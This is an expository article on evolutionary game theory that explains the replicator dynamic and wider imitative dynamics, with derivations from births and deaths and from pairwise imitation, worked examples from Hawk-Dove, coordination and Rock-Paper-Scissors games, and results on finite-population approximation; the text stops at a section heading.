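# Replicator and Imitative Dynamics in Evolutionary Game Theory: Support Invariance, Rest Points and Stability

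## Populations, payoffs and paths: the background

Evolutionary game theory studies large populations whose members interact repeatedly and in which the payoff to each strategy depends on how common the other strategies are. It usually models such a population with a differential equation that describes how each strategy's share changes as strategies with higher payoffs spread. The best known of these equations is the replicator dynamic, in which the per-capita growth rate of a strategy's share equals that strategy's payoff minus the average payoff in the population. It is one of the imitative dynamics, in which agents copy strategies they meet in the population and strategies with higher payoffs have higher growth rates. Because agents can copy only strategies that are already in use, a strategy that nobody uses stays unused, however high its payoff would be. This restriction affects which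 states are rest points, which rest points are stable and which ones the population can reach.

### Origins

Evolutionary game theory began with a puzzle about animal fights. Males of many snake species wrestle each other without using their fangs, and mule deer bucks refrain from attacking an opponent who has turned away and exposed his side. Biologists usually explained such restraint by its benefit to the species, but this requires selection between whole groups, which works only in rather special circumstances. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, asked whether restraint could benefit the individual. They programmed five fighting strategies, simulated 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings, and scored the outcomes as contributions to reproductive success. "Hawk", which always fights dangerously, averaged 80.0 against "Mouse", which retreats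 at the first sign of danger, while Mouse averaged 29.0 against another Mouse. Against Hawk, however, Mouse did better, averaging 19.5 to Hawk's −19.5. So Hawks can spread among Mice and Mice can spread among Hawks, and which strategy is better depends on what the rest of the population is doing. Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy evolutionarily stable if, roughly, no mutant does better in a population where most members already use it.

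The definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy compares payoffs but doesn't describe how a population changes over time. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, described this change with the equation now called the replicator dynamic, which they derived from a population in which offspring use their parent's strategy. Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named the equation in 1983, borrowing Richard Dawkins's word "replicator" for a thing that gets copied. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, point out that the same equation had already appeared in population genetics and in the study of chemical networks.

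Economists took up the theory in the late 1980s. Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, recounts that they first kept the biologists' picture of agents with genetically fixed behaviour, then noticed that models of essentially the same form could describe people making decisions. The replicator dynamic, for example, also describes a population in which people imitate successful opponents. Taylor and Jonker had already mentioned in passing that individuals might switch to strategies that are doing well, though their derivation used only inheritance. John Nash had also sketched, in his 1950 doctoral thesis, a reading of his equilibrium concept in which the players are drawn from large populations and nobody needs to understand the whole game.

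The standard treatments are by Weibull and Sandholm. Weibull's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (1995) links the dynamics to the solution concepts of ordinary game theory, mostly for randomly matched pairs of agents. Sandholm's *Population Games and Evolutionary Dynamics* (2010) allows more general payoffs and starts from the rules by which individual agents revise their choices. His handbook chapter, *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015), condenses that approach.

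### States, supports and faces

The model is a large population in which every agent uses one of $n$ pure strategies, numbered $1$ to $n$. A pure strategy is a way of behaving that involves no randomising. The population state is the vector $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, where $x_i$ is the share of agents who use strategy $i$. The shares are non-negative and sum to one, and the set of all such vectors is the simplex. The simplex is a line segment when there are two strategies and a triangle when there are three, and the triangle's corners are the states in which every agent uses the same strategy.

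In a population of 100 agents, shares can only change in steps of 0.01. The theory idealises the population as so large that shares vary continuously, which makes differential equations usable.

The support of a state is the set of strategies with a positive share there. A face of the simplex is the set of states in which only strategies from a given subset may be present. With three strategies, the simplex is a triangle with seven faces: itself, its three edges and its three corners. A state at which every strategy is present is an interior state, and all other states make up the boundary. For example, $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ has support $\{1, 2\}$ and lies on an edge, while $(0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$ is an interior state even though it is close to a corner. Under imitation, which strategies are present can matter much more than distance, because a strategy with no users cannot spread, while one with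 a single user in a million can.

Formally, a population state $x$ is the same object as a mixed strategy, in which a single player picks strategy $i$ with probability $x_i$. Weibull observes that an agent who meets a random member of a population in state $x$ expects the same payoff as one who meets an opponent randomising according to $x$. The replicator dynamic uses the population interpretation, in which each agent plays a pure strategy and only the population as a whole is mixed.

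### Payoffs

Write $F_i(x)$ for the payoff to strategy $i$ when the population is in state $x$, and $F(x)$ for the list of all $n$ payoffs. The average payoff is the share-weighted mean,

$$\bar F(x) = x_1F_1(x) + \dots + x_nF_n(x).$$

In the most common case agents meet in random pairs and play a symmetric two-player game, one in which both players have the same strategies and a player's payoff does not depend on who counts as player 1. A matrix $A$ then records everything. Its entry $A_{ij}$ is the payoff to an agent who uses $i$ against an opponent who uses $j$. Since the opponent uses $j$ with probability $x_j$, the expected payoff is

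$$F_i(x) = A_{i1}x_1 + \dots + A_{in}x_n, \quad\text{or, for all strategies together,}\quad F(x) = Ax.$$

These payoffs are linear in the state, and the average payoff is $x \cdot Ax$, where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products.

Many interactions involve more than two players at once. Sandholm's main example is commuting, where the delay on a road depends on how many drivers use it, and typically stays almost flat until the road fills up and then rises fast. Suppose a short road takes $1 + 4x_1^2$ time units when a share $x_1$ of drivers choose it, and a long road always takes 2. Counting delay as negative payoff gives $F_1(x) = -1 - 4x_1^2$ and $F_2(x) = -2$, and no matrix $A$ reproduces the squared term. Sandholm therefore defines a population game by any continuous payoff function $F$ on the simplex. Many results on imitative dynamics hold for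 any such $F$, but some need linear payoffs.

### Best replies and Nash equilibrium

A pure strategy is a best reply to the state $x$ if no other pure strategy earns more at $x$. A mixture $y$ is a best reply if $y \cdot F(x)$ is as large as possible. This is a weighted mean of the payoffs $F_i(x)$, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest exactly when $y$ puts all its weight on pure best replies. The best replies to a state therefore form a face of the simplex, which may be a single corner.

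A state $x$ is a Nash equilibrium if it is a best reply to itself. Spelled out by strategy, the condition is

$$\text{if } x_i > 0, \text{ then } F_i(x) \ge F_j(x) \text{ for every strategy } j.$$

In a Nash equilibrium, all strategies in use earn the same payoff, and no unused strategy would earn more. If the strategies in use earn different payoffs, a population of pure imitators can respond, because agents see others doing better. They can't respond when an unused strategy would earn more, because there is nobody using it to imitate.

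For random matching, the Nash equilibria of the population game are exactly the symmetric Nash equilibria of the two-player game, those in which both players use the same (possibly mixed) strategy. In the two-road example above, half the drivers take each road in equilibrium, since $1 + 4 \times 0.25 = 2$.

Every population game has at least one Nash equilibrium. The proof maps each state to its set of best replies. These sets are non-empty and convex and vary with the state in a suitably continuous way, so Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some state belongs to its own set. The proof doesn't show how a population would reach that state. Sandholm uses this to argue for studying dynamics, because the assumption that people play an equilibrium is least convincing in games where proving that one exists requires the full power of a fixed-point theorem.

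### Three running games

**Hawk-Dove.** Two animals contest a resource worth $v$. A Hawk fights and a Dove yields. Two Hawks win or lose with equal chance, and the loser pays a cost $c > v$, so each expects $(v-c)/2$; two Doves get $v/2$ each. This two-strategy game is simpler than the five-strategy simulation of 1973. With $v = 2$ and $c = 4$ the payoffs to the row strategy are:

| | Hawk | Dove |
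| --- | --- | --- |
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

At state $(x_H, x_D)$ a Hawk earns $2x_D - x_H$ and a Dove earns $x_D$. When Hawks are 10 per cent of the population, they earn 1.7 and Doves earn 0.9. When Hawks are 90 per cent, they earn −0.7 and Doves earn 0.1. The payoffs are equal only at $(1/2, 1/2)$, which is the unique Nash equilibrium of the population game. Everyone earns 1/2 there. Everyone would earn 1 in a population of Doves, but that is not an equilibrium because a Hawk would earn 2.

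The two-player game also has two asymmetric equilibria, in which one player fights and the other yields. To play them, the players must know which role each has. Agents in a single population without roles cannot condition their strategies on a role, so no population state corresponds to either equilibrium.

**1-2-3 coordination.** Agents earn something only when they meet a user of their own strategy, and strategy 3 is the best one to agree on:

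| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Here $F_1 = x_1$, $F_2 = 2x_2$ and $F_3 = 3x_3$. An unused strategy earns zero, so any state at which the strategies in use earn the same positive amount is a Nash equilibrium. Each possible support admits exactly one such state, which makes seven equilibria:

| Support | Equilibrium | Payoff to each agent |
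| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 3 |
| 1, 2 | (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 2/3 |
| 1, 3 | (3/4, 0, 1/4) | 3/4 |
| 2, 3 | (0, 3/5, 2/5) | 6/5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | (6/11, 3/11, 2/11) | 6/11 |

In the mixed equilibria, the worse strategies have more users because, for example, strategy 1 needs three times as many users as strategy 3 to give the same payoff. The equilibrium concept alone is not enough to select among the seven equilibria, and their payoffs differ by a factor of more than five.

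**Rock-Paper-Scissors.** A win pays $2 + a$, a draw 1 and a loss 0, with $a > -1$ so that winning beats drawing. In Weibull's ordering, where each strategy beats the next one in the list and the last beats the first, the matrix is:

| | Rock | Scissors | Paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rock | 1 | 2 + a | 0 |
| Scissors | 0 | 1 | 2 + a |
| Paper | 2 + a | 0 | 1 |

The only Nash equilibrium is $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$ for every value of $a$, and every strategy earns $1 + a/3$ there. No corner is an equilibrium, because the strategy that beats the one in use would earn $2 + a$, while the one in use earns 1. No other point on an edge is an equilibrium either, because one of the two strategies present beats the other and earns strictly more. In the interior, the three payoffs are equal only at the centre.

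The parameter $a$ does not move the equilibrium, but it changes how the dynamics behave around it. Sandholm uses a different scale, with 0 for a draw, $w$ for a win and $-l$ for a loss. Subtracting 1 from every entry of the matrix above gives $w = 1 + a$ and $l = 1$ without changing any comparison between strategies. Sandholm's good, standard and bad Rock-Paper-Scissors are then the cases $a > 0$, $a = 0$ and $a < 0$.

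### Paths

A differential equation on the simplex has the form $\dot x = V(x)$, where $\dot x$ is the rate of change of the state over time. The function $V$, called the vector field, gives the direction and speed at which the population moves from each state. The components of $V(x)$ must sum to zero so that the shares continue to sum to one, and a share at zero must not have a negative rate of change. The velocity depends only on the current state, not on time. A path is a function $x(t)$ whose velocity at each time $t$ is $V(x(t))$.

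Some differential equations have many paths from the same starting state. Weibull gives the example $\dot x = \sqrt{x}$ for a single number $x \ge 0$, starting from zero. One solution stays at zero forever. Another is $x(t) = t^2/4$, whose rate of change $t/2$ is the square root of $t^2/4$. A solution can also stay at zero for any length of time and then leave, so there are infinitely many. If a strategy's share obeyed such an equation near zero, the equation would not determine whether an absent strategy stays absent or appears.

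The trouble is that the slope of $\sqrt{x}$ becomes infinite at zero. Lipschitz continuity rules this out. It requires a constant $K$ such that

$$|V(x) - V(y)| \le K\,|x - y| \quad\text{for all states } x \text{ and } y,$$

so that the velocity can change only in proportion to the distance moved. Any vector field with continuous first derivatives on the whole simplex passes, including the replicator dynamic with linear payoffs, which is a polynomial in the shares. The Picard-Lindelöf theorem then guarantees exactly one path through each state. On an unbounded space the theorem needs only a local version of the condition, with a separate constant $K$ for each bounded region. A solution can then still run off to infinity in finite time: $\dot x = x^2$, started from $x = 1$, has the solution $1/(1-t)$, which blows up at $t = 1$. A path in the simplex has nowhere to run off to.

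Two different paths can therefore never cross or merge, because the state where they met would have two paths through it. For the same reason, a path that starts elsewhere cannot arrive in finite time at a state where $V$ is zero. The only path through such a state is the one that stays there, so a moving path can only approach it as time goes to infinity. The theorem also implies that paths depend continuously on where they start. Two populations that begin close enough together remain close over any fixed stretch of time, though they may end up far apart over an unlimited one.

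In general, these guarantees hold only forwards in time. With two strategies, for example, the equation $\dot x_1 = 1/2 - x_1$ pulls the population towards an even split. At $x_1 = 0$ the share is rising, so it would have been negative a moment earlier, and a path starting there cannot be extended backwards within the simplex. Under imitative dynamics, a share at zero stays at zero both forwards and backwards in time, so paths extend over the whole past and future.

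Because the equations are nonlinear, these paths almost never have explicit formulas. Apart from plotting them by computer, we can study them only indirectly, through the sign of a growth rate, the ratio of two shares, or a quantity that always rises along a path.

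## The replicator dynamic and two ways to derive it

The replicator dynamic is the system of equations

$$\dot x_i = x_i\,[F_i(x) - \bar F(x)], \qquad i = 1, \dots, n.$$

The bracket is the payoff to strategy $i$ minus the average payoff, and it equals the growth rate $\dot x_i/x_i$ of any strategy in use. The factor $x_i$ makes the absolute change proportional to the strategy's share as well. The changes sum to zero because the shares sum to one and the payoffs weighted by the shares sum to $\bar F(x)$.

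In 1-2-3 coordination at the state $(0.3, 0.4, 0.3)$, the three strategies earn 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, and the average is 0.68. The growth rates are therefore −0.38, 0.12 and 0.22. Strategy 2 grows although strategy 3 earns more, because a strategy only has to earn more than the average to grow. Strategy 3's growth rate is almost twice strategy 2's, but its share rises less than 1.4 times as fast (0.066 per unit of time against 0.048) because it has fewer users.

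### Births and deaths

The biological derivation counts heads. Let $p_i$ be the number of agents who use strategy $i$ and $p$ the total, so that $x_i = p_i/p$. Payoff now means extra offspring per unit of time, on top of a background birth rate $b$ that all agents share. All agents also die at the same rate $d$, and offspring use the strategy of their single parent. Then

$$\dot p_i = [b - d + F_i(x)]\,p_i, \qquad\text{and summing over strategies,}\qquad \dot p = [b - d + \bar F(x)]\,p.$$

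The quotient rule turns head counts into shares:

$$\dot x_i = \frac{\dot p_i}{p} - \frac{p_i}{p}\,\frac{\dot p}{p} = x_i\,[b - d + F_i(x)] - x_i\,[b - d + \bar F(x)] = x_i\,[F_i(x) - \bar F(x)].$$

The background rates cancel because they affect every head count in the same proportion. They determine whether the population grows or shrinks, but don't affect its composition. Both can vary, for example with the season or with crowding, provided they stay the same for all strategies.

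In a population of 100 Hawks and 900 Doves with $b = 1$ and $d = 3$, Hawks earn 1.7 and Doves 0.9. The number of Hawks therefore changes at rate $1 - 3 + 1.7 = -0.3$ per head, and the number of Doves at rate $1 - 3 + 0.9 = -1.1$ per head. Both groups are shrinking, but the Hawks' share of the population still rises, at a growth rate of $1.7 - 0.98 = 0.72$, where 0.98 is the average payoff.

The derivation assumes that births and deaths happen continuously. If generations are separate, counting births and deaths in the same way gives a difference equation. Taylor and Jonker noticed that this equation can overshoot an equilibrium that the continuous version approaches.

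### Copying agents who earn more

The second derivation keeps the population fixed and lets its members change their minds. Its starting point is a revision protocol, a rule that gives the rate $\rho_{ij}(x)$ at which users of strategy $i$ switch to strategy $j$. Sandholm pictures each agent with an alarm clock that rings at random times. Agents reconsider only when their clock rings, and they respond to current payoffs without trying to forecast. The expected change in a share is then the inflow minus the outflow:

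$$\dot x_i = \sum_j x_j\,\rho_{ji}(x) - x_i \sum_j \rho_{ij}(x).$$

Sandholm calls this the mean dynamic of the protocol. The protocol that leads to the replicator dynamic is pairwise proportional imitation, which goes back to Helbing, in *A Mathematical Model for Behavioral Changes by Pair Interactions*, and to Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*. An agent whose clock rings meets a random member of the population and compares payoffs. If the other agent earns no more, nothing happens. If the other earns more, the first agent copies the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the gap. Write $[a]_+$ for $a$ when $a$ is positive and for zero otherwise. The switching rate, in suitable units of time, is

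$$\rho_{ij}(x) = x_j\,[F_j(x) - F_i(x)]_+,$$

where $x_j$ is the chance of meeting a user of $j$. Substituting this into the mean dynamic gives

$$\dot x_i = x_i \sum_j x_j \Big( [F_i(x) - F_j(x)]_+ - [F_j(x) - F_i(x)]_+ \Big).$$

For any number $a$, $[a]_+ - [-a]_+ = a$, because one of the two terms is always zero. The large bracket is therefore just $F_i(x) - F_j(x)$, and

$$\dot x_i = x_i \sum_j x_j\,[F_i(x) - F_j(x)] = x_i\,[F_i(x) - \bar F(x)].$$

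The average payoff enters the equation because agents meet users of each strategy in proportion to that strategy's share, so summing the payoff comparisons over these meetings compares each strategy's payoff with the average. Agents therefore don't need to know the average payoff.

In the population with 10 per cent Hawks, a Dove meets a Hawk with probability 0.1 and sees a payoff gap of 0.8, so Doves switch at rate 0.08. Doves make up 0.9 of the population, so the flow into Hawk is 0.072. Hawks never switch, because they earn more. The head count gives the same figure, since a share of 0.1 growing at rate 0.72 increases at rate 0.072.

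So far the agents have compared expected payoffs, which an agent is unlikely to know after playing one game. In *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, Fontanari (2024) has them compare the outcomes of single games instead. Copying now goes both ways, because a Hawk who has just fought another Hawk may have earned less than a Dove. At 10 per cent Hawks, a Dove who compares outcomes with a Hawk sees an average positive gap of 0.99, counting unfavourable comparisons as zero. For a Hawk who compares outcomes with a Dove, the average is 0.19. The difference is 0.80, which equals the gap in expected payoffs. This works because the net flow is linear in the payoff difference, so the chance variation in single games averages out. Fontanari divides the gap by its largest possible value, which keeps the copying probability at or below one and only slows the dynamics. If the probability depends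 on the gap in a non-linear way, the replicator equation no longer follows.

### Why copy in proportion to the gap?

Schlag asked which rules an agent should want to use when payoffs are uncertain. One possible rule is to copy anyone who did better. In Schlag's model, agents repeatedly choose among actions whose payoffs are random but lie in a known interval from $\alpha$ to $\omega$. Each agent sees the action and latest payoff of one other agent and remembers nothing from earlier rounds. Schlag called a rule improving if an agent's expected payoff, averaged over the positions in which the agent might start, never falls from one round to the next, whatever the payoff distributions and the current mix of actions.

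"Imitate if better" fails this test. Suppose a safe action always pays 0.4, while a risky one pays 1 with probability 0.45 and 0 otherwise. The risky action has the higher expected payoff, 0.45. But when a safe user and a risky user observe each other, the safe user switches with probability 0.45 and the risky user with probability 0.55. The net flow is therefore towards the safe action, and in a very large population that uses this rule, everybody ends up choosing it. Under proportional imitation, the safe user switches with probability $0.45 \times 0.6 = 0.27$ and the risky user with probability $0.55 \times 0.4 = 0.22$. The difference of 0.05 equals the difference in expected payoff, and the net flow is towards the risky action.

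Schlag proved that a rule is improving exactly when it meets two conditions. First, agents must either keep their current action or copy the one they have just observed, since any other action might be the worst available. Second, when an agent using $i$ with payoff $u$ and an agent using $j$ with payoff $v$ observe each other, the probability that the first switches minus the probability that the second switches must equal $\sigma_{ij}(v - u)$. The constant $\sigma_{ij} = \sigma_{ji}$ lies between 0 and $1/(\omega - \alpha)$, and the highest value gives the largest expected improvement. Among the rules with this highest value, only proportional imitation never copies an agent who did worse, and it also involves the least switching.

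This is a good argument for linearity but a weaker one for the particular rule, because Schlag also describes a rule that needs less information and yields the same expected motion. Under that rule, an agent looks only at its own payoff $u$ and copies whomever it meets with probability $(\omega - u)/(\omega - \alpha)$. Improvement here also assumes fixed payoff distributions, whereas in a game they shift as the population's mix of strategies changes. In Hawk-Dove, the average payoff is $1 - 2x^2$ when a share $x$ of agents are Hawks. Starting from 10 per cent Hawks, agents keep switching to the strategy with the higher current payoff, and the average falls from 0.98 towards 0.5.

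### From a finite population to the equation

In a finite population of $N$ agents, the shares jump at random. Each switch moves the state by only $1/N$, but a short interval contains on the order of $N$ switches. The state hardly changes during that interval, so the switches are draws with nearly the same probabilities, and by the law of large numbers, their sum is almost predictable.

A theorem by Kurtz, in *Solutions of ordinary differential equations as limits of pure jump markov processes* (1970), makes this precise. Let $X^N(t)$ be the random state of the finite population and $x(t)$ the path of the mean dynamic, which must be Lipschitz continuous. If the starting states $X^N(0)$ converge to $x(0)$ as $N$ grows, then for every finite time $T$ and every margin $\varepsilon > 0$

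$$\Pr\Big( \max_{0 \le t \le T} |X^N(t) - x(t)| < \varepsilon \Big) \to 1 \quad\text{as } N \to \infty.$$

So a large enough population stays within the margin throughout the period, with probability close to one. Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, added a rate. For large $N$, the probability that some share strays by $\varepsilon$ or more before time $T$ is at most

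$$2m\,e^{-c\,\varepsilon^2 N},$$

where $m$ is the number of strategies minus one. The constant $c$ depends on $T$, and in their proof it shrinks in proportion to $e^{-2KT}/T$, with $K$ the Lipschitz constant. Keeping the same guarantee over a longer period can therefore require an exponentially larger population.

The order of the limits matters, and here the period is fixed before the population grows. If the population is fixed instead and time goes to infinity, the outcome can be completely different. Suppose that a strategy used by some but not all agents always has some chance of losing a user, as when agents misjudge payoffs and occasionally copy someone who earns less. Imitators can't bring back a lost strategy, so a run of accidents eventually eliminates all strategies but one. Benaïm and Weibull show that this happens in finite time with probability one, for every finite population.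 In Hawk-Dove, the equation leads to an even split, while such a population ends up all Hawk or all Dove and stays that way.

The wait can be very long, though, because the time that the process spends near an attracting state grows exponentially with $N$. Benaïm and Weibull regard the eventual escape as of little practical relevance in large populations. The escape also depends on mistakes or luck. It cannot happen in Hawk-Dove if agents compare exact expected payoffs and copy only strategies that earn more than their own, because the less common strategy always earns more and so never loses users.

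Smaller populations can depart from the equation much sooner. Helbing's *A stochastic behavioral model and a 'microscopic' foundation of evolutionary game theory* considers pedestrians who pass each other on the left or on the right and benefit only from making the same choice as the other person. Under the equation, a population that starts evenly split stays evenly split. In the random model, when spontaneous changes of side are rare enough, the probability distribution develops two peaks, one for each convention. The average over many crowds is then still an even split, but a typical crowd favors one side.

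### Two identities

The first identity concerns the ratio of two shares. If strategies $i$ and $j$ are both in use, subtracting their growth rates removes the average payoff:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{x_i}{x_j} = \frac{\dot x_i}{x_i} - \frac{\dot x_j}{x_j} = F_i(x) - F_j(x).$$

The growth rate of $x_i/x_j$ therefore equals the payoff difference between strategies $i$ and $j$, whatever the other strategies earn. Suppose one agent in a million uses a strategy that always earns 1 more than the only alternative. The two strategies have equal shares after about $\log 10^6 \approx 13.8$ units of time.

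Hofbauer and Sigmund show more generally that a product of powers $x_1^{\alpha_1} \cdots x_n^{\alpha_n}$ has growth rate $\sum_i \alpha_i\,[F_i(x) - \bar F(x)]$ wherever it is defined and positive. The ratio of two shares is the case where one exponent is 1, another is −1 and the rest are 0.

The second identity is that adding a constant $c$ to every entry in column $j$ of the payoff matrix does not change the replicator dynamic. Anyone who meets a user of $j$ gets a bonus of $c$, so every strategy's expected payoff rises by $c\,x_j$. The average payoff rises by the same amount, so the differences stay the same. Multiplying the whole matrix by a positive number $\lambda$ also keeps the paths the same, but the population moves along them $\lambda$ times as fast.

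### All two-strategy games

With two strategies, write $x$ for the share of strategy 1. Since $F_1 - \bar F = (1 - x)(F_1 - F_2)$, the dynamic reduces to one equation,

$$\dot x = x(1-x)\,[F_1 - F_2].$$

Now subtract $A_{21}$ from the first column of the matrix and $A_{12}$ from the second. This leaves zeros off the diagonal and two normalised payoffs on it:

$$a_1 = A_{11} - A_{21}, \qquad a_2 = A_{22} - A_{12}, \qquad \dot x = x(1-x)\,[a_1 x - a_2(1-x)].$$

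Each $a_i$ measures how much better strategy $i$ does than the other strategy against an opponent who uses $i$. If both numbers have the same sign, the bracket is zero at the mixed equilibrium $x^* = a_2/(a_1 + a_2)$. If their signs differ, it never changes sign. Leaving aside the borderline games in which $a_1$ or $a_2$ is zero, this gives four cases:

| $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Path from an interior state | Example |
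| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| − | + | $x$ falls towards 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| + | − | $x$ rises towards 1 | the same game with the labels swapped |
| + | + | towards 0 from below $x^*$, towards 1 from above | coordination |
| − | − | towards $x^*$ | Hawk-Dove |

In one Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 4, mutual defection gives each 3, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. With cooperation as strategy 1, $a_1 = -1$ and $a_2 = 3$, so cooperation declines from every interior state. In the normalised matrix, players get −1 each when all cooperate and 3 each when all defect, which reverses the original ranking. The motion is the same under both matrices, so the replicator dynamic does not move towards a state merely because everyone is better off there.

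The 1-2-3 coordination game restricted to its first two strategies has $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 2$, so $x^* = 2/3$. The worse strategy takes over if more than two thirds of the agents use it at the start.

For Hawk-Dove, with $x$ the share of Hawks, both normalised payoffs are −1 and

$$\dot x = x(1-x)(1-2x).$$

| Share of Hawks $x$ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
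| Rate of change $\dot x$ | 0.0097 | 0.072 | 0.096 | 0.048 | 0 | −0.072 |

The share of Hawks grows slowly at first because there are few Hawks to copy, and slowly again near one half because the payoffs are almost equal. It grows fastest at about 21 per cent. This is one of the rare cases with an explicit solution, in which $x(1-x)/(1-2x)^2$ is proportional to $e^t$. Starting from 10 per cent, the share reaches 40 per cent after about 3.8 units of time and 49 per cent after 8.4. After that, the distance to one half shrinks tenfold about every 4.6 units of time.

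## The wider class of imitative dynamics

Agents can imitate each other without copying in proportion to the payoff gap. They might drop a strategy when they are dissatisfied with its payoff, or keep sampling others until they find someone who is doing well. These rules produce different equations. Under a fairly mild condition on the copying rates, though, a strategy with a higher payoff always has a higher growth rate, and many results about the replicator dynamic need only this property.

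### Imitative protocols

Sandholm calls a revision protocol imitative if it meets two requirements. The switching rate from $i$ to $j$ must have the form

$$\rho_{ij}(x) = x_j\,r_{ij}(x),$$

where the conditional imitation rate $r_{ij}$ is the rate at which a user of $i$ copies a user of $j$ once they have met. It can depend on the payoffs and on the state. Pairwise proportional imitation is the case $r_{ij} = [F_j - F_i]_+$.

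The other requirement ties copying to payoffs. For all strategies $i$, $j$ and $k$,

$$F_j(x) \ge F_i(x) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad r_{kj} - r_{jk} \ge r_{ki} - r_{ik}.$$

Each side of the second inequality is the net rate of copying from $k$ to another strategy, meaning the rate in that direction minus the rate in the opposite direction. So if $j$ earns more than $i$, the net rate from every strategy $k$ must be higher towards $j$ than towards $i$. The condition restricts only net rates, so an agent may sometimes copy someone who earns less. Setting $k = i$ shows that net copying between any two strategies favours the one with the higher payoff.

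Substituting the first requirement into the mean dynamic gives an inflow of $\sum_k x_k x_i\,r_{ki}$ and an outflow of $\sum_k x_i x_k\,r_{ik}$. Both contain $x_i$, which therefore factors out:

$$\dot x_i = x_i\,G_i(x), \qquad G_i(x) = \sum_k x_k\,(r_{ki} - r_{ik}).$$

In most other mean dynamics only the outflow contains $x_i$, since agents can take up a strategy whether or not anyone already uses it.

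Payoff monotonicity now follows by comparing two sums term by term. If $F_i > F_j$, every bracket in $G_i$ is larger than the corresponding bracket in $G_j$, and the weights $x_k$ are the same, so $G_i > G_j$. If the payoffs are equal, so are the brackets. Hence

$$G_i(x) \ge G_j(x) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad F_i(x) \ge F_j(x).$$

The comparison with third strategies does real work in this argument. Zino, Como and Fagnani (2017), in *On imitation dynamics in potential population games*, consider it quite restrictive and ask only that net copying between any two strategies favour the better-paid one. In one of their examples

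$$r_{ij} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac1\pi \arctan\big(K_{ij}\,(F_j - F_i)\big),$$

where the positive constant $K_{ij}$ sets how sharply agents respond to a payoff gap and can differ from pair to pair. Take 1-2-3 coordination at $(0.3, 0.4, 0.3)$, where the payoffs are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, and let $K$ be 10 between strategies 1 and 2 and 1 for the other pairs. The growth rates come out at −0.45, 0.24 and 0.13. Strategy 3 earns the most, but strategy 2 grows faster because users of strategy 1 respond so much more sharply to it. Payoff monotonicity therefore assumes more than a preference for higher payoffs. It also assumes that agents respond to gaps in roughly the same way whichever strategies are involved.

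### Four kinds of rule

Most of the rules in the literature belong to one of four kinds:

| Rule | Conditional imitation rate $r_{ij}$ | Growth rate $G_i$ | Payoffs the agent must know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise comparison | $\varphi(F_j - F_i)$ | $\sum_k x_k\,[\varphi(F_i - F_k) - \varphi(F_k - F_i)]$ | own and observed |
| Dissatisfaction | $a(F_i)$ | $\sum_k x_k\,a(F_k) - a(F_i)$ | own only |
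| Imitation of success | $c(F_j)$ | $c(F_i) - \sum_k x_k\,c(F_k)$ | observed only |
| Success with repeated sampling | $w(F_j)/\sum_k x_k\,w(F_k)$ | $w(F_i)/\sum_k x_k\,w(F_k) - 1$ | those of everyone sampled |

The functions $a$ and $c$ are non-negative and $w$ is strictly positive; $a$ is decreasing, while $c$ and $w$ are increasing. The function $\varphi$ is zero when the other agent earns no more, and otherwise increases with the payoff gap. It must increase, not just be positive, because if agents copied small improvements more readily than large ones, a middling strategy could outgrow the best one.

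Under dissatisfaction, an agent who decides to switch copies a randomly chosen agent, regardless of that agent's payoff. The state changes because agents using strategies with lower payoffs reconsider more often. If all agents reconsidered at the same rate, each strategy would, on average, gain users as fast as it lost them. Under imitation of success, agents ignore their own payoff and are more likely to copy agents with higher payoffs. No agent compares two payoffs under either rule, but strategies with higher payoffs still have higher growth rates.

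Linear versions of both rules give the replicator dynamic. The linear dissatisfaction rule has $a(F_i) = K - F_i$, with $K$ no smaller than the highest possible payoff, and is essentially Schlag's rule that uses only an agent's own payoff. The linear rule for imitation of success has $c(F_j) = F_j - K$, with $K$ no larger than the lowest payoff. We therefore can't tell from the path of the shares which of these rules the agents follow. The rules do differ in how much switching lies behind the net flow. At the even split in Hawk-Dove, everyone earns 1/2, and agents who use pairwise proportional imitation don't switch. Dissatisfied agents with $K = 2$ copy whomever they meet at rate 1.5, and half of those people use the other strategy, so each agent switches at rate 0.75. The flows in the two directions cancel in the equation, but a finite population keeps fluctuating around the even split.

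Weibull describes a noisy form of pairwise comparison. Agents see both payoffs with random errors and copy the other person if that person seems to earn more. Let $H(d)$ be the probability that a strategy seems better when its true advantage is $d$. Then $r_{ij} = H(F_j - F_i)$, which is positive even when $j$ is worse, and the growth rate is $\sum_k x_k\,[H(F_i - F_k) - H(F_k - F_i)]$. If the difference between the two errors is uniformly distributed over a wide enough range, $H$ is linear and the result is a constant multiple of the replicator dynamic. Other smooth error distributions give approximately the same result near an interior rest point, where the payoffs are almost equal and $H$ is close to linear. This is some reason to use the replicator dynamic as a benchmark when the exact rule is unknown, but the approximation may not hold far from such a point.

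Sandholm judges whether a rule suits the model by the information it requires. Agents who reconsider only occasionally should not need much data, so a rule that requires them to know the average payoff may be too demanding. Repeated sampling meets this standard even though its formula has a sum in the denominator, because the sum results from the way agents search and they never calculate it.

### The Maynard Smith and imitative logit dynamics

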